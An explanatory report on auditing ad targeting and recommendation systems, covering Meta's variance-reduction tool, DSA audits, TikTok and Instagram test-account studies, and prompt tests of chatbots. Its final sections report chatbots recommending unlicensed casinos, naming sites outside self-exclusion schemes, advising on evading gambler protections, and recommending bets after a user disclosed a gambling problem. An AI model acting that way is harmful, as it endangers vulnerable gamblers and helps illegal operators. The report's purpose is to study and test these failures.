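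This happens because the software looks for whatever the people on an uploaded list have in common. If an employer uploads a list of 1,000 mostly male mechanics, those shared traits might include following motor racing or watching videos about engines. Other people with those habits are mostly men too. Deleting the gender field removes only one of thousands of traits, and the software still finds the same people using the rest.

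In the tests, Special Ad Audiences complied with its rule about inputs but did not achieve the rule's purpose. Meta ended the tool as part of a later settlement with the US government.

### A rule about the outcome

The later settlement, in June 2022, resolved a lawsuit over housing ads. ProPublica, which had exposed racial exclusion on Facebook nearly six years earlier, noted that it and other researchers had kept finding problems in delivery while the company promised fixes. The settlement instead set a limit on how far an ad's actual audience could differ from the audience eligible to see it. Meta built the Variance Reduction System (VRS) to meet that limit, and Imana and colleagues describe how it works.

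1. An advertiser marks an ad as being for housing. Meta also looks for unmarked housing ads and refuses to run them without the label.
2. Meta works out the eligible ratio. It takes the people who fit the advertiser's targeting and saw any ad on Meta in the past 30 days, and calculates what share of all those ad views, or impressions, went to each group.
3. Once the ad is running, Meta calculates the delivery ratio, which is each group's share of the impressions of this particular ad.
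4. The system compares the two and adjusts Meta's bids to bring them closer together.
5. It repeats the measurement throughout the campaign.

The measure of the gap is

Variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Suppose women account for 55% of the eligible impressions and men for 45%, but 70% of the impressions of an ad for a flat in Leeds Street go to women and 30% to men. The variance is ½ × (0.15 + 0.15), or 0.15, so 15% of the ad's impressions would have to move from women to men to match the eligible ratio. The system moves them by applying a multiplier to the bid in Meta's auction formula. If the bid is 10, the predicted click rate for a man is 1% and the quality score is 0.02, the ad's total value is 10 × 0.01 + 0.02, or 0.12, and it loses to a rival worth 0.14. A multiplier of 1.3 raises the total to 0.15, so the ad wins the auction and the man sees it.

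The part of the system that chooses the adjustment receives a numerical summary of the person and the latest variance, but not anyone's race or gender. It has learned from past data which adjustment tends to narrow the gap. In effect, Meta uses the summary as a proxy for race and gender to correct a skew that proxies helped to cause.

But Meta needs to know which groups users belong to in order to measure the gap. It takes gender from users' profiles and estimates race from surname and postal area, using census statistics, then adds random noise to the totals to protect individuals. A similar rule for depression or gambling would be much harder to apply, because no census table links surnames to either. The company would have to ask people, infer the condition, or find a group of volunteers.

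### What the reviewer could check

The settlement set targets for the share of ads that must stay within a given variance. Meta proposed the consulting firm Guidehouse to verify compliance, the Justice Department consented, and Meta paid the firm. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers May to August 2024. The results below are for housing ads with more than 1,000 impressions.

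| Measure | Required share of ads | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse recalculated the figures and found no difference from Meta's, but it started from totals that Meta had supplied. It had no individual records for the period, so it tested parts of the process on its own artificial data. It noted that results depended on how certain Meta had to be before assigning someone a race, and that the calculation left out some impressions, such as those from people whose sex or area was unknown. Guidehouse judged that none of this changed its conclusion.

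Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse ran no ads, so it could do little to check whether Meta's totals were right, and that it saw no cost data. They ran their own ads in a study published in June 2025. The study had 36 pairs, each consisting of the same ad run once marked as housing and once unmarked, on separate audiences drawn from North Carolina voter records. Because advertisers must declare real housing ads, they used ads for hair products, golf, universities, insurance and finance. Each ad ran for a day on a $20 budget.

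For race, the variance was above 10% for all 18 unmarked ads and below 10% for all 18 marked ads, 15 of which were below 5%. The gender results were less informative because 15 of the 18 unmarked ads were already below 5%. The researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratio, so they estimated it by averaging the delivery of the marked ads, which makes it less surprising that those ads were close to the estimate. Still, very different ads reached audiences with a similar racial balance when marked, which is hard to explain unless the system was working.

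The marked ads also reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching each thousand people cost 12% more. With the hair-product ad, which normally skewed towards Black women, the system reached fewer people in both groups in four of six comparisons. Lawyers call this levelling down, because the gap narrows without anyone gaining. When the researchers split the same budget equally among four groups and ran a separate campaign for each, they reached more people at a lower cost, so the losses came from Meta's design rather than from fairness itself.

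The targets left gaps. They are based on impressions, so an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would score as balanced. They also give every ad equal weight, regardless of size. Using public data on nearly 33,000 political ads as a stand-in, the researchers calculated that if Meta exempted the largest 19% of ads, as the 81% target for race would allow, about 79% of all impressions would not be covered. They had no evidence that Meta did this, but Guidehouse's published figures could not rule it out.

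Meta extended the system to American job and credit ads in October 2023, according to the company's announcement, *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023). No court enforced any target for those ads, and the lack of enforcement seems to have made a difference. When Imana and colleagues marked the hair-product ad as housing, Black users received 43–44% of its impressions. When they marked it as a job or credit ad, the share was 55–60%, not far below the 60–65% for the unmarked ad. This comparison used one ad and three audiences, so it is only suggestive.

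Ebadolahi (2025), writing for the civil rights group Upturn, used the research to propose minimum standards in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*. She wants such systems to cover insurance, education and health care, and to allow independent outside audits. She also observes that the VRS addresses only race and gender. It therefore leaves out disability, the characteristic closest to health, although the government's complaint alleged discrimination on that ground too, according to the Justice Department's page on the case.

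Court oversight was due to last until 27 June 2026. The department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports by Guidehouse, the last revised in December 2024. Unless the court extended the agreement, Meta no longer has to meet the targets or submit to the reviewer. Meta's page on housing, job and finance ads, updated a month before oversight was due to end, lists limits on targeting and does not mention the VRS. The page is about what advertisers may select, so the omission doesn't show that Meta has switched the system off. Outsiders would now need to repeat the paired test to find out.

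### Health segments for sale

Advertisers can also reach sensitive audiences without using the platform's menu or their own lists. Data brokers sort people into segments, such as "frequent traveller", and sell access to them through ad exchanges, where companies buy space on other firms' websites and apps. A platform that handles these sales may carry health segments even if its rules forbid them.

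In June 2023 Jon Keegan and Joel Eastwood published *From “Heavy Purchasers” of Pregnancy Tests to the Depression-Prone*, based on a spreadsheet from Xandr, an ad exchange that Microsoft had bought. The researcher Wolfie Christl had found the file, dated May 2021, on Xandr's public documentation site. It listed about 650,000 audience segments and the brokers who supplied them. In February 2025, WIRED's *Google Ad-Tech Users Can Target National Security ‘Decision Makers’ and People With Chronic Diseases* reported that brokers were also offering segments of people with serious illnesses or heavy debts through Google's tool for large ad buyers, against Google's policies.

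A list of segments shows what was on offer, but not how many advertisers bought a segment or whether its label was true. A broker might call people "depression-prone" based on little more than age and shopping habits. For judging the rule, the label matters more than its accuracy. Many of these segments named a health condition, so the platform could have found them with a keyword search instead of a subtle test for proxies. Microsoft has since announced the closure of Xandr's tool for ad buyers, but brokers can sell the same segments elsewhere.

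### What the DSA auditors looked at

The leaked lists came from a researcher and from reporters. In the EU, the Digital Services Act (DSA) also requires the largest platforms to hire auditors every year, and these auditors can request internal evidence that outsiders never see. *Beyond the Checkbox* examined the first round of audits, which were published in late 2024 and covered August 2023 to June 2024. It found that the auditors had made little use of this power when checking compliance with Article 26(3), which bans ads based on profiling with special-category data.

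The auditors checked YouTube's menu of options and TikTok's banned keywords. The firm EY, which audited Facebook and Instagram and wrote nearly identical reports on them, relied on contracts, noting that the advertiser was contractually responsible for the data used in its campaign. A contract may settle who is to blame for a misused customer list, but it is not evidence of whether Meta's own software infers an illness and uses it to deliver ads.

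The earlier tests show how much these checks could miss. "Sugar substitute" would pass an inspection of the menu because it doesn't name an illness, and Special Ad Audiences would pass an inspection of the inputs. To find out whether health affected delivery, an auditor would have to compare what people with and without signs of an illness saw.

*Beyond the Checkbox* proposes doing this with simulated users, and criticises the current incentives for auditors. TikTok's auditor, KPMG, admitted that it could not verify some points and reached negative conclusions on them, while other platforms received good marks for claims without published accuracy figures. A firm that looks less closely may produce a better result for its client. In the auditors' defence, the act sets no standard of evidence for testing inferences, and the confidential annexes may describe more work than the public versions.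 The auditors may also have improved in later rounds, which the study does not cover.

### Should there be lists of sensitive data at all?

In *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), the legal scholar Daniel Solove argues that laws should stop giving special protection to categories of data such as health and religion, because ordinary data can act as a proxy for them. He says that if a law protects only data that state a sensitive fact openly, companies can get around it by inferring the fact from other data. Extending the law to all data that could support such an inference would cover nearly all personal data, and the category would lose its purpose. He would instead regulate according to how a company uses data and what harm or risk results.

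The arithmetic supports him. Suppose 5% of people have a certain illness, and three everyday habits are each three times as common among people who have it as among those who don't. Each habit alone is a poor clue. But for someone with all three, the odds of having the illness rise from 1 to 19 to 27 to 19, a probability of about 59%, if the habits are otherwise unrelated. Real habits usually are related, so the true figure would be lower, but an ad system can draw on thousands of them. Special Ad Audiences showed in practice that weak clues can combine in this way.

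Lists are still useful, even though these objections are correct. A list of fields to delete fails in the way Solove describes, but a list can also be used to forbid the open sale of a segment named after an illness, or to specify which groups an auditor should compare. The VRS needed a list for such comparisons. It could measure unequal delivery only because the settlement named sex and race, and it did not cover disability because the settlement's targets did not include it. Even a rule based purely on harm would need a list of the harms and the people at risk.

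Lists are also easy to enforce. A regulator can establish in an afternoon that a broker sells a "depression" segment, whereas proving that an ad harmed depressed people could take years. Proxies are also often less precise than the real label. An advertiser who can target only "Sugar substitute" wastes money on dieters, which protects some people with diabetes by making them more expensive to find. This protection has weakened as platforms have taken over the search, because Meta's software can combine weak clues with no extra effort from the advertiser.

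Solove is therefore right that deletion cannot be the main protection, but he goes too far in proposing to abandon the categories. The evidence favours keeping the list and requiring companies to measure how their systems treat people with a listed attribute, rather than to remove the attribute.

### A proxy in free text

All these tests relied on something an outsider could count. The targeting category "Sugar substitute" has a name and an estimated audience, so a researcher can ask how many people in each group have it. A conversation with an assistant has no such unit. A woman might write that she pricks her finger before breakfast, keeps sweets in the car and has to see the eye clinic every year. A language model could easily infer diabetes from these remarks, even though she never named it and none of them is a listed targeting category.

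A single remark about keeping sweets in the car identifies almost nobody as having diabetes. It would make little sense to call each such remark a proxy, and absurd to ban the chatbot from remembering it. The model picks out people with diabetes by interpreting the remarks together, and this inference may never appear as a written label that the company could find and delete. The company might also store a summary such as "prefers low-sugar recipes and needs regular meals", which would pass a keyword filter while keeping most of the inference.

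For free text, it is better to define a proxy by its effect. Remarks are a proxy for a condition if they change the system's choices in the same way as stating the condition openly would. Researchers could test this by adapting the paired-ad method. They would write three histories that are identical except that one states the condition, one only hints at it and one does neither, and then make the same unrelated request after each. If an ad for a personal loan appeared in 12 of 100 runs after hints about debt and in 4 of 100 runs after a neutral history, the formula of Sapiezynski and colleagues would give a skew of 0.5. A similar skew after the open statement would suggest that the system had inferred the debt from the hints and used it to choose ads.

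The test could not identify a violation without a rule about which differences are acceptable. An assistant that responds to hints of diabetes by suggesting a restaurant with earlier sittings also treats the user differently, but she would probably welcome it. The VRS could be designed to shrink every gap because an ad for a flat should be equally visible to men and women. The company behind an assistant would have to specify which differences it allows for each kind of output. For example, it might allow helpful changes to an answer but no changes to the ads beside it. Outsiders could then check the ads with invented histories, but they would still not know how many real users had written something similar.

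## Test-account studies of recommendation feeds

Researchers can also test feeds with fake accounts. They give each account an age and a country, script what it watches, and record every video the platform recommends. They see the feed itself, whereas the ad researchers had to work mostly from Meta's totals. The method can show whether a platform breaks its own rules on recommending posts, but not how many real people get a similar feed.

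### How researchers build a test

Suppose a team wants to know whether a feed pushes sad videos at 13-year-olds. It registers two accounts with the same date of birth and country. The test account watches sad videos to the end and skips everything else, while the control account watches every video for the same few seconds. The team runs both at once, because popular videos change from day to day, and then labels the recommendations by hand or with an AI model. The basic measure is

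Effect = harmful share of the test feed − harmful share of the control feed

If 60 of 200 videos in the test feed are harmful, compared with 10 of 200 in the control feed, the effect is 25 percentage points. Researchers also report how soon the first harmful video appeared and how the harmful share grew over a session. The time to the first harmful video is the weakest of these measures, because a single video can appear by chance.

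One pair of accounts is not enough, because two feeds can differ a great deal for reasons unrelated to the script. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) ran accounts that behaved identically and found that the hashtags on the videos in their feeds overlapped by only about 10% on average. The figure was 35% in the study they were repeating, from about three years earlier.

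Labelling adds its own errors. Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, checked an AI model against native speakers on 300 videos. In the French sample, only half the videos it flagged were harmful (a precision of 0.50), and it caught only a third of the harmful ones (a recall of 0.33). A rough correction is

Estimated share = flagged share × precision ÷ recall

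This raises a flagged share of 32% to about 49%. The human labels are also an imperfect standard, since the two native speakers in each country agreed on only 80% of the videos before discussing them.

### Sadness and self-harm on TikTok

Early tests focused on what drives the feed and how quickly it shows harmful content. In a 2021 test described by Xue, Corso and colleagues (2025) in *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok*, the Wall Street Journal used more than 100 automated accounts and found that watch time played a central part in what TikTok recommended. In a later test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, cited by Eltaher, Gajula and colleagues (2025) in *Protecting Young Users on Social Media*, TikTok showed simulated teenagers suicide-related content within 2.6 minutes and eating-disorder content within 8 minutes.

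For Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025), researchers registered three accounts in France as 13-year-olds and scrolled by hand for several hours, watching videos about sadness or mental health twice and skipping the rest. All three accounts received sad videos in the first five minutes, before they had shown any preference. After 15 to 20 minutes, almost every video concerned mental health, and up to half were sad or depressive. Two accounts received videos expressing suicidal thoughts within 45 minutes, and the third did in under three hours. In a similar test in 2023, Amnesty found that within 20 minutes more than half the feed concerned mental health struggles.

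TikTok has a written limit on repeating subjects such as sadness, but Amnesty's researchers found no sign that the limit interrupted these feeds. TikTok did not respond to the findings before publication.

The researchers then copied one account's viewing history onto new accounts, which watched the same videos for the same length of time. After a 30-minute wait, the researchers collected 201 recommendations without watching or skipping any, to avoid changing the feed. They repeated this with longer stretches of the history and added baseline accounts that watched only harmless videos, for 12 automated accounts in all. When 4.9% of the copied videos were sad ones that the original account had watched, almost 13% of the new recommendations were sad. At 7.6%, the share rose to 16%. Self-harm videos also led to more self-harm recommendations, but the effect was weaker.

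The 4.9% is a share of videos and doesn't reflect how long the original account watched each one. It had watched the sad videos about twice through and skipped most others, so it was reasonable for TikTok's software to treat sadness as the account's main interest. That makes the increase less surprising, but a repetition limit is supposed to override this kind of prediction.

In *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026) asked whether TikTok distinguishes someone expressing distress from someone seeking help. In January 2026 they ran 30 American accounts for a week and collected 8,727 videos. They started half the accounts with searches such as "I feel depressed and lonely" and half with searches such as "depression help". After that, they watched mental health videos for an extra 25 seconds on some accounts, skipped them and watched other videos for longer on some,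 and gave every video 6 to 8 seconds on some.

The videos an account watched affected its feed much more than its initial search did. Mental health videos made up about 45% of what engaged accounts saw, whichever search they began with, compared with 16–20% for passive accounts and 11–13% for accounts that avoided them. But engaged accounts saw more potentially harmful videos after a search expressing distress (27% of all videos) than after a search for help (18%).

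"Potentially harmful" videos included misleading self-diagnosis and "toxic positivity", meaning cheerful advice that dismisses real distress. These two types outnumbered suicide and self-harm videos. In a check of 100 videos, the labelling model identified every mental health video, but only 63% of the videos it labelled as mental health were correctly labelled, so the correction above would reduce the 45% to about 28%. According to the appendix, about 42% of the engaged accounts' feed was potentially harmful, which is hard to reconcile with the overall rates because searches supplied only about 5% of the videos. The gap between engaged and avoidant accounts is more reliable than the rates themselves, because the same model labelled both.

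Jamie and colleagues also conclude that one search has a lasting effect, because mental health videos never disappeared from the avoidant accounts' feeds. But every account had searched for the subject, so the study had no control accounts to test this claim. TikTok may show some of these videos to any new user, as it did in the first five minutes of Amnesty's test.

### Instagram and YouTube

*Pervasive-by-design* (2025), from the British suicide prevention charity Molly Rose Foundation, reports the highest rates of harmful recommendations. The foundation registered accounts as a 15-year-old girl and used them for months to look at posts about suicide, self-harm and depression. In May and June 2025 it then watched 300 recommended Instagram Reels and 342 TikTok videos in a row, and classed 97% of the Reels and 96% of the TikTok videos as harmful.

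Most of the harmful videos were classified that way because they contained intense misery or despair, which the foundation considers dangerous in large amounts. About 8% of the Reels promoted or glorified suicide or self-harm, down from 13% in a smaller test in 2023. The researchers deliberately trained the feeds and had no control account, so the 97% figure measures how completely Instagram can fill a feed with one theme, but not how easily a teenager would end up with such a feed. The test also ended before Ofcom's children's codes took effect.

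Some of the foundation's other findings don't depend on the percentages. Instagram had blocked searches for every hashtag the foundation had studied in 2023, but its recommendations had hardly changed. TikTok displayed suggested searches beside videos, and despite TikTok's written rule on search suggestions, some led to more self-harm material. Both platforms had added a button for young users to give feedback on recommendations, as Ofcom asks in its codes. The button also let the test account request more videos about despair, and the platforms promised similar content for 30 days.

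The relevant evidence on YouTube comes from Eltaher and colleagues, who compared it with TikTok and Instagram. According to Xue and colleagues' summary, accounts with a stated age of 13 encountered harmful content more often and sooner than older accounts did. Jamie and colleagues report that Xue's team found almost no difference between teenagers and adults on TikTok. Neither result suggests that a younger stated age gives much protection.

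### Gambling and eating disorders

Saffari and Pierri's study is one of the few to include gambling. It used three accounts for each of four stated ages (13, 16, 19 and 40) in France, Italy and Sweden, and collected 36,971 videos. An AI model labelled a sample of them. At first the accounts only scrolled. In April 2026 they scrolled, searched for words such as "casino", "restrictive diets" and "alcohol" in the local language, and scrolled again.

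When the accounts only scrolled, the model flagged about 23% of videos in France and up to 49% in Italy as harmful. "Harmful" covered 13 categories. The largest was sexually suggestive videos, which made up 24 of the 39 percentage points in Italy's average. The researchers also compared two ways of showing 3,417 videos to the model. Under one or both methods, it flagged 101 videos as gambling, 173 as disordered eating and 25 as suicide or self-harm. These counts don't show how common gambling is in an ordinary TikTok feed, because they include search results, and the accounts had searched for gambling and dieting but not self-harm.

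Harmful videos made up 35–56% of search results, with no visible block or warning. For accounts set up as 13-year-olds, 24–35% of the results fell into categories, including gambling, that the researchers classed as restricted to adults. This was about the same share as for adult accounts in the same countries. When scrolling resumed, the feeds returned to roughly their earlier state.

That recovery seems to contradict the lasting trace reported by Jamie and colleagues, but the scripts may explain the difference. Saffari and Pierri's accounts paused for only half a second to a second between scrolls, whereas Jamie and colleagues' accounts watched each search result for 10 to 15 seconds. Mosnar and colleagues found that watching had the strongest influence on TikTok's recommendations, so accounts that barely watched anything provided little of the input that most affects the feed.

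None of these accounts behaved like the man who wants to stop betting. To test his situation, researchers could have accounts watch tipsters' clips to the end for two weeks and then skip every betting clip, while control accounts kept watching. The researchers would measure how many days the clips took to fade from the feed, if they faded at all.

### Marketing that the law doesn't count as an ad

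Test accounts can also check compliance with the ban in Article 28(2) of the Digital Services Act (DSA) on profiling minors for ads. For *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues set up four pairs of TikTok accounts in Germany in December 2025. Each pair matched a minor aged 16 or 17 with an adult aged 20 or 21 of the same gender and with the same interest: beauty, fitness, gaming or politics. The accounts spent a day searching for their subject and watching, liking and saving relevant videos. They were then active for an hour a day for ten days, still engaging only with that subject.

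The researchers dropped the politics pair because its feeds filled with AI-made satire and disputes in Pakistan that were hard to label. The other three pairs received 7,095 videos, 1,346 of them with commercial content. Two researchers checked 113 videos and found that the AI model had classified the type of content correctly in about 90% of them.

The DSA defines an ad as something a platform presents "against remuneration specifically for promoting that information". If a cosmetics company pays TikTok to show a video, the video is an ad. If the company pays an influencer to praise a lipstick, it is not, because TikTok receives nothing for promoting it. The researchers measured how closely each kind of marketing followed an account's interest:

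Profiling effect = share of the account's ads on its own subject − share on that subject among same-age accounts with other interests

For the minor interested in beauty, 136 of the 148 commercial videos outside the legal definition (92%) were about beauty. For the other two minors, 5 of 89 (6%) were, a difference of 86 percentage points.

| Interest | Ads TikTok was paid to show: minor / adult | Other commercial videos: minor / adult | Profiling effect for the other videos: minor / adult |
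|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 21 / 6 | 148 / 240 | 86 / 60 points |
| Fitness | 0 / 301 | 45 / 233 | 84 / 67 points |
| Gaming | 7 / 208 | 44 / 93 | 93 / 87 points |

TikTok showed the three minors only 28 paid ads, and these did not consistently match their interests. Solarova and colleagues conclude that TikTok complies with the ban. The evidence is consistent with that, but 28 ads are too few to establish it. The gaming minor's ads matched more often than chance would predict, but there were only seven of them.

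The minors also saw 237 other commercial videos, 223 of them without a disclosure label. The profiling effect for these videos was at least five times the 10 to 16 points found for adults' paid ads. However, this compares a feed's ranking with an ad auction. An account that watches and likes beauty videos will get more of them, and some will be marketing. Comparing commercial videos with ordinary ones in the same feed would show whether TikTok personalizes marketing more strongly than other content.

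The legal gap exists either way, because marketing chosen by profiling reaches minors and most of it is unlabelled. Solarova and colleagues propose defining an ad by its commercial purpose and requiring platforms to find ads that lack labels.

### Whether scripted accounts resemble people

Meta rejected the Molly Rose Foundation's conclusions and defended its safety measures for teenagers, according to CARE's *Tik Tok and Instagram accused of targeting children* (2025). One objection to all these studies is that no teenager behaves like a scripted account, and the researchers largely accept it. The Molly Rose Foundation says its test does not represent what a typical child would see. Saffari and Pierri describe their rates as an upper bound on what TikTok can serve to accounts that follow simple rules of behaviour, not an estimate of what real users see.

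Scripted accounts can exaggerate how much a feed concentrates on one subject. A real 13-year-old who watches a sad video may watch football and cooking videos next, which gives TikTok other subjects to recommend. The test accounts were also new, so a few hours of sad videos made up nearly all the data TikTok had on them.

Other differences could make test accounts understate what real users see. Amnesty International's automated accounts never liked, saved or followed anything, and at most 21% of the videos in their feeds were sad or about self-harm, a far smaller share than for the accounts run by hand. Amnesty suggests that a real phone may send TikTok more information than the automated setup did. Jamie's accounts scrolled through 40 videos a day, while the median user sees about 90, according to research cited by Xue and colleagues.

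Platforms may also treat test accounts differently from ordinary ones. TikTok banned five of the accounts run by Mosnar and colleagues near the end of their study and 15 more afterwards. In Italy, it banned the team's accounts so quickly that they could not run their test. Saffari and Pierri's accounts also disguised their location, so TikTok may have handled them unusually, which could have affected the high rates they found in Italy. Likes and follows made through TikTok's website were often missing from its records, even for ordinary accounts, so some scripts may have sent weaker signals than their designers intended.

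How much the objection matters depends on the claim. If TikTok says it breaks up runs of sad videos for teenagers, a long unbroken run on an account with a stated age of 13 shows that the safeguard can fail, even if the account is unusual. To estimate what share of teenagers have a similar feed, researchers need records from real users.

### Testing an assistant the same way

A test account on a feed only has to watch or skip, but on an assistant it has to send messages that each fit the previous answer. Amnesty could copy a viewing history exactly, but if researchers send the same messages to two chatbot accounts, the replies will differ and the script may soon stop making sense. Researchers could write messages that work whatever the assistant says, but these would sound a little stiff. They could also have a language model play the user, but that would make the accounts harder to compare.

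The conversations would also have to continue for weeks, because a one-evening test might examine little more than a saved note and miss the profile that ChatGPT builds from many chats. For the man who lost his savings, a team could write 30 conversations about work, travel and football and spread them over three weeks. Two of them would mention his gambling losses in the test accounts but would be about a broken boiler in the control accounts. A third group of accounts would have the gambling conversations but memory turned off, to show what the assistant does without it.

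At the end, every account would ask what to do on Saturday. Answers vary from run to run, so one casino suggestion proves little. Suppose the assistant suggests gambling in 4% of answers to control accounts and 12% of answers to test accounts. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs about 180 independent answers from each group. It cannot ask one account 180 times, because all the answers would depend on the same stored memory and each question would become part of the history that shapes later answers. Using a non-personalized temporary chat would keep the questions out of that history, but it would not test memory.

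The team would therefore need many accounts, each used for only a few questions. With five questions per account, the test and control groups would need at least 72 accounts in total, and more if answers from the same account tended to agree. Jamie and colleagues used 30 accounts for a week. All the groups would have to run at the same time, because the company might update the model partway through.

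Labelling an assistant's answers would also be harder. A feed draws on a shared pool of videos, so researchers can label a video once even if ten accounts receive it, and another team can often watch it later. An assistant writes a new answer each time, so researchers have to label every answer and publish the transcripts so others can check the labels. They also have to decide how to count an answer that lists a casino eighth among ten suggestions.

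The labels would also have to distinguish promoting gambling from steering the man away from it. The measures used for feeds would then still work: the share of answers that promote gambling unasked, the number of conversations before the first such answer, and whether the share grows over the weeks.

Researchers who test chatbots may also have less legal protection. Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that automated accounts may break TikTok's terms of service, but argue that Article 40(12) of the DSA permits them for research on systemic risks. They collected only publicly available data about videos. An answer in a private chat is not obviously public, so a team testing ChatGPT might not be able to use the same argument.

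## Prompt tests of live chatbots

The tests that journalists and marketing firms have run on chatbots are much simpler than a three-week trial with invented life histories. The tester types a prompt, records the answer and any ad below it, and counts the results. Anyone can repeat such a test in an afternoon, but it usually shows how an assistant treats a new user, because the tester has given it little to remember.

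### Casinos on request

Peigné and Portocarrero (2026), in *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites*, describe a two-week test in ten countries by Investigate Europe, a team of investigative journalists. It covered ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Grok, Meta AI, Claude and Mistral's Le Chat. Reporters asked in each country's language for casinos with the biggest bonuses, for sites that don't ask for proof of age, and for sites outside national self-exclusion schemes such as GamStop. In three quarters of the replies, the chatbots recommended gambling sites with no licence in Europe.

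The website AlienWP gives a breakdown that is missing from Investigate Europe's article. Meta AI recommended an unlicensed casino in response to 27 of 30 prompts, Gemini to 26 and ChatGPT to 22. The chatbots recommended one for 18 of 21 prompts each in France and Poland, and for 14 of 21 in Britain. AlienWP doesn't explain where it got these numbers, but they fit a design with three prompts per chatbot in each country, or 210 replies in all. If three quarters of the 210 replies named an unlicensed casino, then roughly 80 of the 120 replies from the other four chatbots did. Peigné and Portocarrero found Claude the most likely to avoid naming such operators, so Grok, Copilot and Le Chat probably did worse than that average.

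Some of the prompts almost forced a bad answer. Every casino with a British licence must take part in GamStop, so a chatbot asked for casinos outside the scheme can only name unlicensed ones or decline. All seven chatbots named sites. The replies to a more ordinary request, for casinos with the "best bonuses and fast payouts", are stronger evidence of a fault because the chatbots could have named legal casinos. In Greece, ChatGPT answered this request with ten casinos, all on the Greek regulator's blacklist.

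Some people who ask for a casino outside GamStop may just want a bigger bonus, but those with the clearest reason to ask have barred themselves from the legal sites. An assistant can recognize from the request alone, without memory or a profile, that the user might have self-excluded, and could suggest a helpline.

The Guardian published the British part of the investigation. eWeek's *AI Chatbots Point Users to Illegal Gambling Sites, Investigation Finds* (2026) reports that the newspaper put six prompts about unlicensed casinos to Copilot, Grok, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Gemini. All five could be pushed into recommending illegal operators, and some gave advice on getting around checks that protect gamblers. Only Copilot and ChatGPT opened any answers with a health warning, and only two of the five mentioned support services for addiction. CARE, a campaign group, gives the same count in *AI chatbots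 point vulnerable users to illegal online gambling* (2026). A chatbot that mentioned a helpline in a single answer counts the same as one that did so every time. Peigné and Portocarrero give no equivalent figure for the ten countries.

OpenAI told Investigate Europe that ChatGPT is trained to refuse requests that facilitate illicit behaviour and that it had done so here, offering "factual information and lawful alternatives". That claim is hard to reconcile with the Greek list. Microsoft said Copilot has several layers of protection, including automated safety systems and human review. Google told The Guardian that Gemini is designed to give helpful information while highlighting risks where appropriate. Meta, X, Mistral and Anthropic did not respond to Investigate Europe. A European Commission official said the Commission was in contact with national authorities and would assess whether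 to act.

OECD's *AI Chatbots Promote Illegal Gambling and Advise on Bypassing Safeguards* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, classes the episode as direct harm to vulnerable people, which is more than the evidence supports. Reporters typed the prompts, so the tests show what a gambler could obtain, but not how many gamblers asked for it or lost money as a result.

Paulo Dimas, who heads the Center for Responsible AI in Portugal, blames the training data. He told Investigate Europe that illegal operators flood the internet with promotional pages, and that models learn their marketing language. Web search may also contribute, since Microsoft said Copilot draws on various websites. Whatever the cause, a company could check each casino in a draft answer against the national regulator's list of licensed operators and remove any that aren't on it. This would require knowing the user's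 country but nothing about their gambling.

### Where the advertising ban stops

OpenAI bans gambling ads and keeps other ads out of conversations about gambling. Under those rules, someone in Greece who asked ChatGPT for a casino should have seen no ad below the answer, but the answer itself named ten illegal casinos. If one of them had tried to buy an ad there, OpenAI would have reviewed the company, its ad and its website, and should have rejected it. Being named in the answer gave the casinos a better position than an ad, free and without those reviews.

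The advertising rules don't cover the answer because nobody paid OpenAI for it, but usage policies do. According to *A.I. Bots Show Signs of Gambling Addiction, Lack of User Protection*, a blog post by the gambling-addiction treatment company Birches Health, OpenAI and Google prohibit using their models to facilitate real-money gambling. These policies depend on the model recognising and declining such requests, which the models often didn't do in these tests.

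An operator that cannot buy ads can exploit the gap by paying for flattering reviews on other websites and hoping that a chatbot repeats them. The EU's definition of an ad leaves a similar gap for influencers' videos on TikTok. To close the gap in chatbots, a company would have to base its rule on the product, so that an unlicensed casino is unacceptable in answers as well as ads.

### A disclosure that lost its force

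The casino tests used direct requests, but Jon Reed, a journalist at the technology site CNET, tested a situation closer to that of the man who wants to stop betting. He asked ChatGPT and Gemini for sports betting advice, then said he had a gambling problem and asked about it, and then asked for betting advice again. Both chatbots recommended bets without acknowledging what he had told them, according to Tulane University's *CNET* (2025), a summary of Reed's story.

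Yumei He, who teaches management science at Tulane, told CNET that the models had probably given the first request more weight than the disclosure. The repeated talk of betting tips had weakened the disclosure's effect: "You're diluting the safety keyword." A chatbot normally receives the earlier messages again each time it answers, so the disclosure was still in the text, but on this account it had too little influence on the next reply.

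This suggests that an earlier disclosure can have less influence as other material is added to the conversation. Birches Health notes that OpenAI has said its safeguards in general work better in short, common exchanges than in long ones. But Yumei He offered the dilution explanation for one reporter's chats, and others are possible. The models may have treated the gambling question as finished once they had answered it, in which case the amount of betting talk around it would make no difference.

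No one seems to have directly replicated Reed's result, and the companies have since replaced the models Reed used. Common Sense Media (2025), an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, found related evidence when it tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI on teenagers' mental health. The chatbots processed messages independently and failed to recognise when several symptoms together indicated a crisis. *Can Large Language Models address problem gambling?*, a preprint, tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 with nine prompts based on a standard questionnaire about problem gambling, and treatment professionals judged the replies. It is closer to Reed's subject, but it tests how a chatbot responds to the problem itself, whereas Reed's result concerns the request that comes afterwards.

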